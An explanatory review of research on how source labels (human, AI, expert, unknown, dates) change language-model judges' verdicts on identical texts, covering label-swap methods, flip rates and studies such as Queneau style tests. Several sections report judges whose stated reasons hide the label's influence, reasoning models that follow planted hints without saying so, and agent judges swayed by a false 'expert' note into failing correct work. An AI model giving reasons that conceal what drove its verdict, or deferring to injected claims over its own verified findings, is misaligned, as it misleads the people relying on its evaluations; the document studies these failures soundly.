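# How author and source labels change language models' evaluations of identical text

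## How a label swap tests a language model judge

A language model judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between texts. In the usual setup, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang describe in *JudgeSense* (2026), the model receives one or two texts and an instruction on what to decide, then returns a verdict from a small fixed set, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or the letter A or B. Judges are cheap and fast, and they match human preferences often enough to have replaced human raters in much of AI evaluation.

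AI researchers use language model judges to compare models. Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed reference model. According to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, automated evaluations, often graded by a language model, are increasingly central to how organisations measure what AI can do. Developers also use a judge's preferences between answers in training, to decide which kind of answer to reinforce. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) also lists retrieval and step-by-step reasoning as uses, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

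Outside AI development, models now assess student essays, job applications and computer code, according to *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025). Scientific peer review has begun to use them too. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one clearly marked AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. It was therefore not quite a judge in the strict sense.

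In single-text scoring, the judge rates one text on a scale, while in paired choice it picks the better of two texts. Scoring suits tasks that need an absolute mark, such as rubric-based grading and educational feedback (*RealMath-Eval*, 2026). However, Ye, Wang and colleagues argue in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) that context can easily sway the score when there is no reference answer. Paired choice gives the judge something to compare against, but it can also produce a winner when the two answers barely differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models assess closely matched answers in both formats. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet on many questions the same judges consistently picked one answer over the other. A label that changes many paired choices might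 therefore barely affect scores, so results from the two formats need to be interpreted separately.

Language model judges often read text with a name attached, such as an essay with the student's name, a paper with its authors' universities, or a chatbot's answer with the model's name. A source label is a statement in the prompt about who or what produced a text, and it can be true or false. The actual source is the person or model that produced it. The label effect is the change in a score or choice caused by the source label alone, and it can be large. Haverals and Martin found that 13 models picked the same AI-written passages 34.3 percentage points more often when they swapped the human and AI labels.

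### Changing the label and nothing else

Suppose a judge gives correctly labelled human essays an average score of 7 and correctly labelled AI essays an average of 6. The gap could come from the labels or from the essays, because human and AI writing differ in length, vocabulary, kinds of mistakes and sometimes quality. Scoring more essays would not separate these explanations, because every human essay would still have a human label and every AI essay an AI label.

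A label swap separates the effect of a source label from the effect of the text itself. The experimenter shows the judge the same text under different source labels and compares the verdicts. Because the text is identical each time, any systematic difference must come from the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a prompt that contains a question, two responses and then one sentence about each response, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." A second version of the prompt swaps the two labels and changes nothing else. The judge returns the number of the response it considers better and a brief reason. The labels need careful wording because the verb can change along with the author, as it does in this prompt, where humans "write" and language models "generate". Haverals and Martin dealt with a similar mismatch by repeating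 their test with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored".

Most designs add a blind condition, which is the same evaluation with no source label shown. It gives a baseline. In single-text scoring the baseline reveals which label is doing the work: if a text scores 7.0 blind, 7.1 as human work and 6.4 as AI work, the judge is marking down AI rather than rewarding humans. Paired choice is less informative on this point, because each labelled prompt normally contains both labels at once, and a bonus for one looks just like a penalty for the other. There the blind condition mainly records which text the judge prefers on its content. (It does not guarantee ignorance. A judge may still guess the author from the style.)

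When choosing between two texts, many judges tend to favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. If the text labelled human always came first, a bias of that size could be mistaken for a label effect. Experimenters therefore randomise the order or run each pair in both orders.

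The test also needs repeated runs, since a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Repeated runs do not make up for a badly balanced order, though. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts from run to run but still strongly preferred one position.

### Flip rate and net shift

Take 100 pairs of texts, each with a text X and a text Y. With X labelled human and Y labelled AI, the judge picks X in 60 pairs. With the labels reversed, it picks X in 40. Behind those totals lie four kinds of pair:

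| Choice when X is labelled human | Choice when X is labelled AI | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 35 |
| X | Y | 25 |
| Y | X | 5 |
| Y | Y | 35 |

The flip rate is the share of paired choices that change, in either direction, when the labels are swapped. Here the judge switched away from X in 25 pairs when X lost the human label and switched to X in 5, so the flip rate is 30%. The net shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chooses a text. The judge's choice of X fell from 60% to 40%, so the net shift is 20 points, which is also 25 minus 5.

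The net shift can never exceed the flip rate, and it can be far smaller. If 15 of 100 choices moved each way, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the net shift would be zero. A reader also can't calculate the flip rate from the totals before and after the swap. Totals of 60 and 40 are consistent with flip rates from 20% to 100%, depending on how many choices moved in the opposite direction to the net shift.

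McNemar's test, which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measures whether the labels had an effect in a consistent direction. It leaves out the 70 pairs that did not change and tests whether the 30 changed pairs split evenly between the two directions. If the labels had no consistent effect, a split at least as lopsided as 25 to 5 would occur about three times in ten thousand.

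Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Marioriyad and colleagues define a "verdict shift rate" as the share of judgments that change, which is a flip rate, but their tables report a difference between two selection rates, which is a net shift. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for the share of identical runs that disagree with the majority verdict, with no labels involved. As a measure of noise, this share is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree with each other. If 14% of runs on a question go against the majority and the judge never calls a tie, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time.

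### Noise from running the same prompt again

Suppose the experimenter runs the identical prompt twice, with the same labels, and 10 of the 100 choices change. Some of the 30 flips in the example must then be noise, meaning those choices might have changed even without the label swap.

Part of this noise is deliberate. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, traces between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation in its judges' scores to the temperature the researchers chose. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same material at temperature zero, through a cloud service. About 5% of the main judge's verdicts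 flipped, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. A plausible cause is small numerical differences that arise from how busy servers batch their work, though Ayyagari did not test this.

Verdicts can vary much more between runs at higher temperatures or when the texts are closely matched. At the default temperature, Yagubyan's two judges disagreed with their own majority verdict in 13.6% of runs on average. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

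*Jagged Judges* (2026) uses this repeat-run consistency as the baseline for measuring any other change in a judge's verdicts, and an older result from Ye and colleagues shows why. They showed judges the same answers under anonymous aliases and then under the names of well-known models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdict changed in 14.2% of cases, but it also changed in 14.4% of cases when the test was repeated without changing the names, so the 14.2% does not by itself show a label effect.

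The obvious correction is to subtract: 30 flips minus 10 leaves 20. This matches the net shift of 20 points, but only because of the numbers in the example, and the subtraction can mislead badly. To see why, consider one pair of texts. Let *p* be the chance that the judge picks X when X has the human label, and *q* the chance when X has the AI label. If runs are independent and there are no ties:

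- two runs under opposite labels disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*);
- two runs under the same label disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first labelling and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second.

Subtracting the average of the same-label disagreement rates from the opposite-label rate gives (*p* − *q*)², the square of the shift in the judge's chance of picking X. With *p* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.3, opposite-label runs disagree 58% of the time and same-label runs 42%. The difference is 16 points, although the label moved the chance of picking X by 40 points. If the judge's choice always followed the label, the difference and the shift would both be 100 points.

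Bellibatlu and colleagues encountered the same problem when they reworded a judge's instructions. If a judge already disagrees with itself often, rewording can't reduce its agreement much further, so subtracting the noise can make the judge look stable. When a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, they report the results but do not interpret them. The judge in the worked example, with 10 changes in 100, is exactly at this threshold.

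Random noise distorts the net shift less than the flip rate, because random changes go both ways and cancel on average. Noise makes the net shift less precise but doesn't push it up or down. More runs restore the precision. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But real effects can cancel too. If a judge favours the human label on poems and the AI label on computer code, the net shift over a mixed set could be zero even if the labels decide many individual verdicts. The only sign of this would be a flip rate well above the repeat-run rate.

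### Separating the label from the author

Some experiments ask whether a judge favours its own work. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own output higher than equally good output from others. A self-label tells the judge that a text is its own, and an other-label tells it that another model wrote the text. Crossing the two labels with two actual sources gives four scores:

| Actual source | Self-label | Other-label |
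|---|---|---|
| The judge's own text | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Another model's text | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Across each row, the self-label adds 0.5 points to the text's score, which is the label effect. Down each column, the judge's own text scores 0.1 points higher, which is the effect of the actual source. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 0.5 minus 0.5, which is zero, so the self-label adds as much when it is false as when it is true.

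An experimenter who used only truthful labels would see just two of these cells, the judge's own text at 5.0 and the other model's at 4.4. The gap of 0.6 would look like a strong preference by the judge for its own writing, but five sixths of it comes from the label.

The interaction can also be nonzero. If the other model's text had scored 4.5 under the self-label instead of 4.9, the label would have added 0.5 to the judge's own text but only 0.1 to the other model's, an interaction of 0.4. A judge might produce a pattern like this if it recognises its own style and discounts claims of authorship that don't fit.

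The 0.1 for the actual source could reflect self-preference, or the judge's text could be slightly better. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or questions with known answers. Measuring the label effect doesn't require one, because the label swap compares each text with itself.

A judge can also infer authorship without a label. If a user asks a chatbot to grade an answer that appears in the conversation as the chatbot's own earlier reply, the answer's position implies who wrote it. Researchers can test this implicit attribution by moving the answer to a different place in the conversation without changing its wording.

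### Stated and unstated reasons

Most judges explain their verdicts, but the explanation may not mention the label. The label's influence is unstated when it changes the verdict but the judge gives other reasons. For example, a judge might pick a response labelled as expert work for its "clarity", then pick the other response for its "clarity" once that one has the expert label. Another judge might write that it trusts the response because an expert wrote it. The label may have influenced both judges equally, but a reader of the second judge's explanation can see that influence and decide whether the label deserved that weight.

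The acknowledgment rate is the share of a judge's written explanations that mention the label as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues do not count explanations that only repeat an attribute while summarising the input, because the judge has to use it as a justification. They do count a remark that the attribute is "not a factor", which at least brings it to the reader's attention. They check explanations only where the decision flipped, reasoning that unchanged cases give no evidence of influence and would dilute the figure. Some decisions flip because of random variation between repeated runs rather than because of the label, so even a judge whose explanations were always accurate would score below 100%.

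"Unstated" does not imply deceit, since Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether an omission is deliberate. In the prompt that Marioriyad and colleagues used, the judge gives its choice before its reason, so the explanation justifies a verdict already given and may be a poor guide to what produced it. The evidence that a label mattered comes instead from how the verdict changes when the labels are swapped.

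## Expert, human, AI and unknown labels, and the reasons judges give

Two studies measure how much source labels change a judge's choices and how often the judge mentions the labels. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B.

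Both studies use 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt has one sentence on the source of each: it "was written by a human author", "was written by a human expert in the field", "was generated by a large language model (LLM)" or "was generated by an unknown source". The labels don't depend on the actual sources. People wrote all the ELI5 answers, so every LLM label there is false.

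The labels swap between runs while the texts keep their positions, so a fixed preference for the first position cancels out. The judges run at temperature 0.

### The order of the labels

The table gives the net shift towards the first-named label, in percentage points. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash figures come from the 2026 study and the Gemini 2.5 Flash figures from the 2025 one.

| Judge | Texts | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
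|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ELI5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LitBench | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Two of the open-weight judges gave similar results on ELI5. The human label beat the LLM label by 6 points with Llama 3 70B and by 7 with Qwen3 235B.

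The expert label had a larger effect than the plain human label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled expert and the other unknown, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. This is a net shift of 18 points, compared with 7 for the human label. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown.

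The judges almost never mentioned these labels. In the 2025 study, neither judge mentioned them in any condition. In the 2026 study, the highest acknowledgment rate for source labels was 2%, from Qwen3 on ELI5.

### How firm the order is

The published "verdict shift rates" are net shifts, since some are negative and a share of flipped verdicts can't be. The share of verdicts that flipped could therefore be higher. McNemar's test for statistical significance requires the number of flips in each direction. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 6 points is significant at the usual 5% level only if six verdicts followed the label and none moved the other way. A shift of 7 points is significant if at most one verdict moved the other way, and shifts of 5 points or less are never significant.

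Some verdicts would probably reverse by chance alone. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-4o twice at temperature 0 and found that 4.6% of its verdicts changed on a set of general user questions. If Marioriyad and colleagues' judges were about as noisy, most of the shifts in the table are too small to distinguish individually from chance.

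Among the larger shifts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 22 points on LitBench is significant for any number of flipped verdicts consistent with the published selection rates, and GPT-4o's 16 points is significant for almost any such number. The 18-point shift for the expert label would not be significant only if about three quarters of the verdicts had flipped.

Gender labels provide a rough check. Across six judges and two datasets, they produced net shifts between −6 and +4 points in no consistent direction, which Marioriyad and colleagues treat as no effect. The human label's shifts of 6 or 7 points on ELI5 are hardly bigger, but every source comparison in the table favours the same side. A small preference for human labels on factual answers is therefore likely, though the comparisons reuse the same 100 pairs and so are not independent tests.

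The full ranking is less certain. The evidence for putting "expert" at the top comes from one judge on one dataset, and no published comparison tests the expert label directly against the human label. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on stories also don't fit a single scale. The human label beat the LLM label by 22 points and the LLM label beat the unknown label by 5, so the human label should beat the unknown label by well over 20 points, but the measured gap is 6.

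The "unknown" label fits poorly at the bottom of the ranking because its sentence uses the verb "generated", as the LLM label does, so a judge may read it as a hint that a machine produced the text. It also differs from a blind condition, which neither paper's results tables include.

The second study also adds less independent evidence than a new study normally would. Of the nine source and date comparisons that both papers report for GPT-4o, eight have identical values. The ninth, human over LLM on ELI5, is 4 points in the first paper and 6 in the second. Marioriyad and colleagues may have reused the earlier runs, or GPT-4o may have given nearly the same results in new ones, but in either case the replication comes from the other judges.

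The best-supported result is that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured stories with a human label over those with an LLM label. The same preference probably exists for factual answers but is small.

### Dates, which some judges did mention

The same studies tested date labels, telling judges that one text "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The 2026 study also labelled authors as educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, and Black or White. The next table shows results for two of its judges on ELI5. A positive shift favours the first-named label, and "mentions" is the acknowledgment rate.

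| Labels | GPT-4o: net shift | GPT-4o: mentions | Qwen3 235B: net shift | Qwen3 235B: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over LLM | 6 | 0% | 7 | 2% |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 0% | 32 | 57% |
| Educated over uneducated | 14 | 2.5% | 51 | 76% |
| Old over young | 12 | 0% | 17 | 0% |
| Male over female | 2 | 0% | −2 | 0% |
| Black over White | −1 | 0% | −3 | 46% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 responded to the date about equally strongly, yet only Qwen3 mentioned it. Two other judges make an even closer match. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B both shifted by 37 points towards the newer label. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Llama in none. Mentioning the date clearly did not remove its effect. (It might still have reduced it. A comparison between different models can't rule that out.)

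The ethnicity labels show the opposite mismatch. Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Gemma in 25%, although neither judge's choices moved by more than 3 points. A high acknowledgment rate therefore doesn't show that a label changed the verdicts. Part of the mismatch may come from how acknowledgment is defined. The 2025 paper counts an explanation only if it gives the label as a reason for the verdict, while the 2026 paper counts any explicit reference to the label. Neither paper's description of the measure specifies whether people, a keyword search or another model did the counting.

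The same two judges rarely mentioned dates when evaluating stories. Qwen3's rate fell from 57% for factual answers to 5% for stories, and Gemma's fell from 46% to zero. Their net shifts fell much less, from 32 to 29 points for Qwen3 and from 37 to 31 for Gemma. The judges may have mentioned dates less because age is a more natural criticism of a factual answer, which can go out of date, than of a story.

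These figures also only partly support the 2026 paper's general claim that creative writing makes judges more sensitive to labels. GPT-4o's response to the human label fits the claim. With date labels, however, five of the six judges shifted less on stories than on factual answers. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, whose story choices moved 71 points towards the 2025 label.

Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in those explanations, although at least 71 of its 100 verdicts must have changed with the labels. This is the clearest case of unstated influence in either study. Judges had far fewer reasons to mention the source labels on ELI5. If only six pairs in 100 depended on the label, a judge that always disclosed its influence would have mentioned it in about 3% to 6% of its explanations, which is only slightly more than zero. Failure to mention a label is stronger evidence of unstated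 influence where the label had a large effect, as the human label did on stories.

### What a short reason can reveal

Because the judge wrote its reason after its verdict, the reason can't have produced the verdict, although it could still describe the cause accurately. The wording of the prompt makes an accurate description less likely. It tells the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then asks for "a brief explanation of why this response is better". This is a question about the response, so a judge swayed by the expert label can answer it by naming a real strength of the chosen text, and most texts have some. The near-zero acknowledgment rates show that a reader of these explanations would not have learned about the label's influence, but not that the judge would have denied it if asked directly.

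Explanations can also change more visibly with the labels. Haverals and Martin found that judges made opposite arguments about the same literary passages when the labels changed, whereas one model assessing political statements explicitly cited the author's nationality.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open-weight judges two paraphrased summaries by the same model, first without labels and then with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to older summarising software. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by an average of roughly 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

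The reported distance of 0.75 is hard to accept. Under the paper's formula, it requires a similarity of −0.5 between the two explanations, which would be very unusual for two English paragraphs about the same summaries. The figure may be something else, such as the share of explanations that changed. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. With the plain judging prompt, one labelling moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, but the reverse labelling hardly moved them at all. A preference for one of the labels should have moved verdicts in both directions. The study supports little beyond the point that explanations are easy to rewrite.

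### Research on unstated influences

Wider research on whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers mostly uses questions with known answers instead of judging tasks. An experimenter plants a cue, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that models argued step by step for the answer the cue favoured without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also often followed a planted hint and rarely mentioned it.

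Later work separates the chain of thought from the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In most cases, the model mentioned the hint somewhere in its output, but a person who read only the answer would have missed it. The gap between thinking traces and answers varies widely by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of its traces and 72.5% of its answers.

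A judge's short reason corresponds to the answer in these experiments, so a reasoning judge could discuss the label at length in its thinking even if its reasons never acknowledge it. An auditor would learn more from the thinking trace, where the provider makes it available. Even there, 11.8% of the influenced cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* contained no mention.

Counting how often models mention a cue can also mislead, because two models that are equally vulnerable to it may mention it at very different rates. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added three kinds of distraction to 500 school maths problems: irrelevant facts, a stray number close to the right answer, and a friend's wrong answer. The distractions turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 1.3% of GPT-4o's trials and 1.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-4o acknowledged the added material in only 13% of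 trials, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Studies also differ in what they count as a mention. Sun and colleagues counted a mention of the friend's wrong answer only if the model rejected it, so their rate partly measures how often a model noticed the trap and said so. Marioriyad and colleagues' 2025 definition covers nearly the opposite case, in which a judge gives the label as a reason for its choice. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an explanation of the first kind. After reading that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, it wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy and chose the better one. A simple count of mentions would not distinguish this explanation from one by a judge that had followed the crowd.

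*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) scores separately whether the reasoning mentions the cue and whether it commits to following it. The second is harder to score. Two models that graded the same transcripts reached an agreement of about 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Simple keyword searches can count mentions that aren't there. When Sun and colleagues labelled 50 responses by hand, a keyword filter disagreed with them on five, all for this reason, and a model grader disagreed on one.

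Training or adjusting a model to mention cues more often does not necessarily make it rely on them less. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests one such adjustment, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. On a set of science questions, the adjustment raised Gemma 3 12B's acknowledgment rate from 47% to 54%, but the share of answers that used the cue barely changed, from 71% to 70%. The rate of using the cue without mentioning it fell from 48% to 42%, so readers gained some information.

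### Newer judges

A related test suggests that newer judges react less to names than the 2024 and 2025 models in Marioriyad and colleagues' studies. Lukassen and colleagues took 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of real models. They gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an older, weaker one, such as Llama-2-7B. A judge influenced by reputation would have moved towards the worse answer. None of the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met the paper's criterion for bias.

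Under that criterion, a judge counts as biased only if the confidence interval for its rate of changed verdicts, after subtracting repeat-run noise, lies entirely above 5 in 100. The test could easily miss an effect like GPT-4o's 6 points for the human label on ELI5. The prompt also told the judges not to favour certain names, and the test compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how these judges would treat a human or expert label. On faulty arguments, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) finds that source labels swayed GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than they swayed people.

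Newer models still give weight to experts in at least one related setting. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that check the work of AI agents and can run code or query databases to do so. In a note added to the prompt, the researchers falsely claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which limits the role of chance.

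They then varied the supposed author of the note for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and counted how many extra errors it reported in failed pieces of work. The note had the most influence when it came from a domain expert and the least when it came from an earlier AI judge. This resembles the top and bottom of Marioriyad and colleagues' order of known sources, but here the source comments on the work rather than producing it. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so the expert's authority mattered only when it backed a claim about the work.

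These judges also left a much fuller record than a one-line reason. Brown and colleagues had another model compare each judge's work with and without the note. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, it attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful changes to excessive trust, meaning that the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, as the task required, but failed the work because the expert had failed it.

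## Literary style judged under human and AI labels

Haverals and Martin gave 13 models and 556 people a test of literary style, which also showed a preference for stories with a human label.

The texts come from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, as a dream and in slang. A man on a crowded bus quarrels with another passenger, and later a friend tells him to add a button to his coat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a one-line instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a haiku." They removed stray chatbot phrases from the results but did no other quality control.

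The judges read a short description of the style and picked the version that matched it better. In the blind condition, the texts were labeled "Version A" and "Version B". In the true-label condition, the labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A third condition swapped these two labels. Each person judged five styles under a single condition, so nobody could notice the swap. Each model judged all 30 styles under every condition, three times each.

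| Judges | AI text chosen, blind | AI text chosen, true labels | AI text chosen, reversed labels | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, the models had no overall preference between Queneau's and GPT-4's versions, and people slightly preferred GPT-4's. With true labels, the models chose Queneau's version about 70% of the time.

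The 3,488 model verdicts come from only 13 models and 30 pairs of texts, and many of the verdicts are repeat runs, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, all 13 models favoured the human label, and each had a larger effect size than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted most and Llama 4 Maverick least. In 29 of the 30 styles, the models chose GPT-4's text more often when it was labelled as human.

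The labels shifted choices much more when the two texts were evenly matched. In 12 styles, GPT-4's version won between 30% and 70% of the models' blind choices, and the labels shifted choices by 48 points on average. In another 12 styles, one version won more than 80% of blind choices, and the average shift was only 16 points. This is partly because a text that already wins 90% of the time has little room to gain. But the 34.3-point shift also comes from a test with many close contests, so labels would probably change fewer choices where one text is clearly better.

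### Plainer labels and more AI writers

The original labels contrasted a famous author with a piece of software, so Haverals and Martin repeated the model test with other label wordings. They also repeated it once at temperature 0 instead of 0.7.

| Labels | Blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
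| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", temperature 0 | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

The shift went in the same direction under every new wording, and even an award did not make the AI label an advantage. Haverals and Martin describe these shifts as comparable in size to the original, but the neutral labels reduced the shift by about a third. The claim that models are 2.5 times as biased as people therefore holds only for the original wording, the only one that people saw.

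Nearly all of the reduction came from the condition with true labels. Calling GPT-4's text human-written helped it about as much whether or not the label named Queneau. Naming Queneau and GPT-4 mattered much more when the names were correct, possibly because the models had been trained on the book. If so, Queneau's name would carry more weight on a passage he wrote than on one he didn't. Haverals and Martin did not test this explanation.

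A second study tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all 30 exercises, and the same 14 models judged every version against Queneau's at temperature 0, producing 17,596 usable decisions. The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time blind, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a shift of 25.8 points between the two labeled conditions. The shift ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, but the average stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 when any one model was left out. This is close to the first study's result with neutral labels, so roughly 25 points summarizes the human label's effect on these judges better than 34.3.

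### A broken rule and a Cockney accent

One of the 30 exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, even replacing the name of a railway station with "Saint-Thingy". GPT-4's version contains nine e's, four in French place names and the rest in ordinary words such as "crowded" and "side".

| Judges | GPT-4's lipogram chosen, blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Change |
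|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 38.7% | 18.2% | −20.5 points |
| Models | 37.1% | 28.9% | 63.9% | +35.0 points |

Haverals and Martin conclude that people applied the rule whatever the label, while the models relaxed it for a supposedly human author. The evidence that people applied it consistently is weak. Nearly half the people in the blind condition chose the text that broke the rule, so many of them can't have been checking for e's. The fall from 38.7% to 18.2% is from 12 of 31 people to 6 of 33, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. This fall is also the most extreme human result among the 30 styles. With about 30 people per style and condition, sampling error alone would produce most of the variation between styles in the human data.

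The models' 35-point gain is more reliable because it fits the general pattern, but leniency may not be the cause. Language models are poor at tasks that involve individual letters. GPT-4o Mini defended GPT-4's text by falsely claiming that it succeeded in "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". If this explanation reflects its judgment, the model missed the mistake rather than excusing it, and may have relied on the label because it couldn't check the rule. Other explanations look more like excuses. Mistral Medium, for example, preferred the faulty text for its readability.

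The Cockney exercise has no rule to check. Wright respells almost everything to imitate the accent, so the reader nearly has to say the words aloud. GPT-4 mostly relies on vocabulary such as "bloke" and "knickers in a twist". The models chose GPT-4's version in 59.0% of comparisons without labels, 23.1% with true labels and 89.7% with reversed labels. The shift of 66.7 points between true and reversed labels was the models' largest for any style. People's choices shifted by 11.6 points.

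The judges' explanations changed just as much. Under true labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation", and Mistral Medium 3 dismissed GPT-4's text as ordinary English with some slang. Under reversed labels, Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible", and Mistral Medium 3 found GPT-4's more natural. Both views are defensible, because heavy respelling captures an accent but is also hard to read. The label affected which of these facts the judges treated as decisive.

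### How the explanations change sides

Haverals and Martin analysed 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second study to see how common such reversals are. In each pair, the same judge compared the same two texts, once with true labels and once with reversed labels. The judge's choice flipped in 1,899 pairs, or 32.5%.

Three language models then coded every explanation without seeing the authorship labels. They recorded which of six criteria the explanation used and which text each criterion favoured, and a result counted only if at least two models agreed. A reversal means that a judge used the same criterion both times but to favour different texts.

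| Criterion | Pairs using it in both explanations | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice, slang and spelling | 5,056 | 31.4% |
| Formal rules, such as metre | 1,204 | 30.1% |
| Fit with the genre | 2,854 | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 1,364 | 25.4% |
| Originality | 260 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,057 | 9.0% |

Depending on the criterion, between 85% and 97% of the reversals moved towards the text labelled human. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of real science fiction when his text was labelled human, but as a distraction from the story when it was labelled AI.

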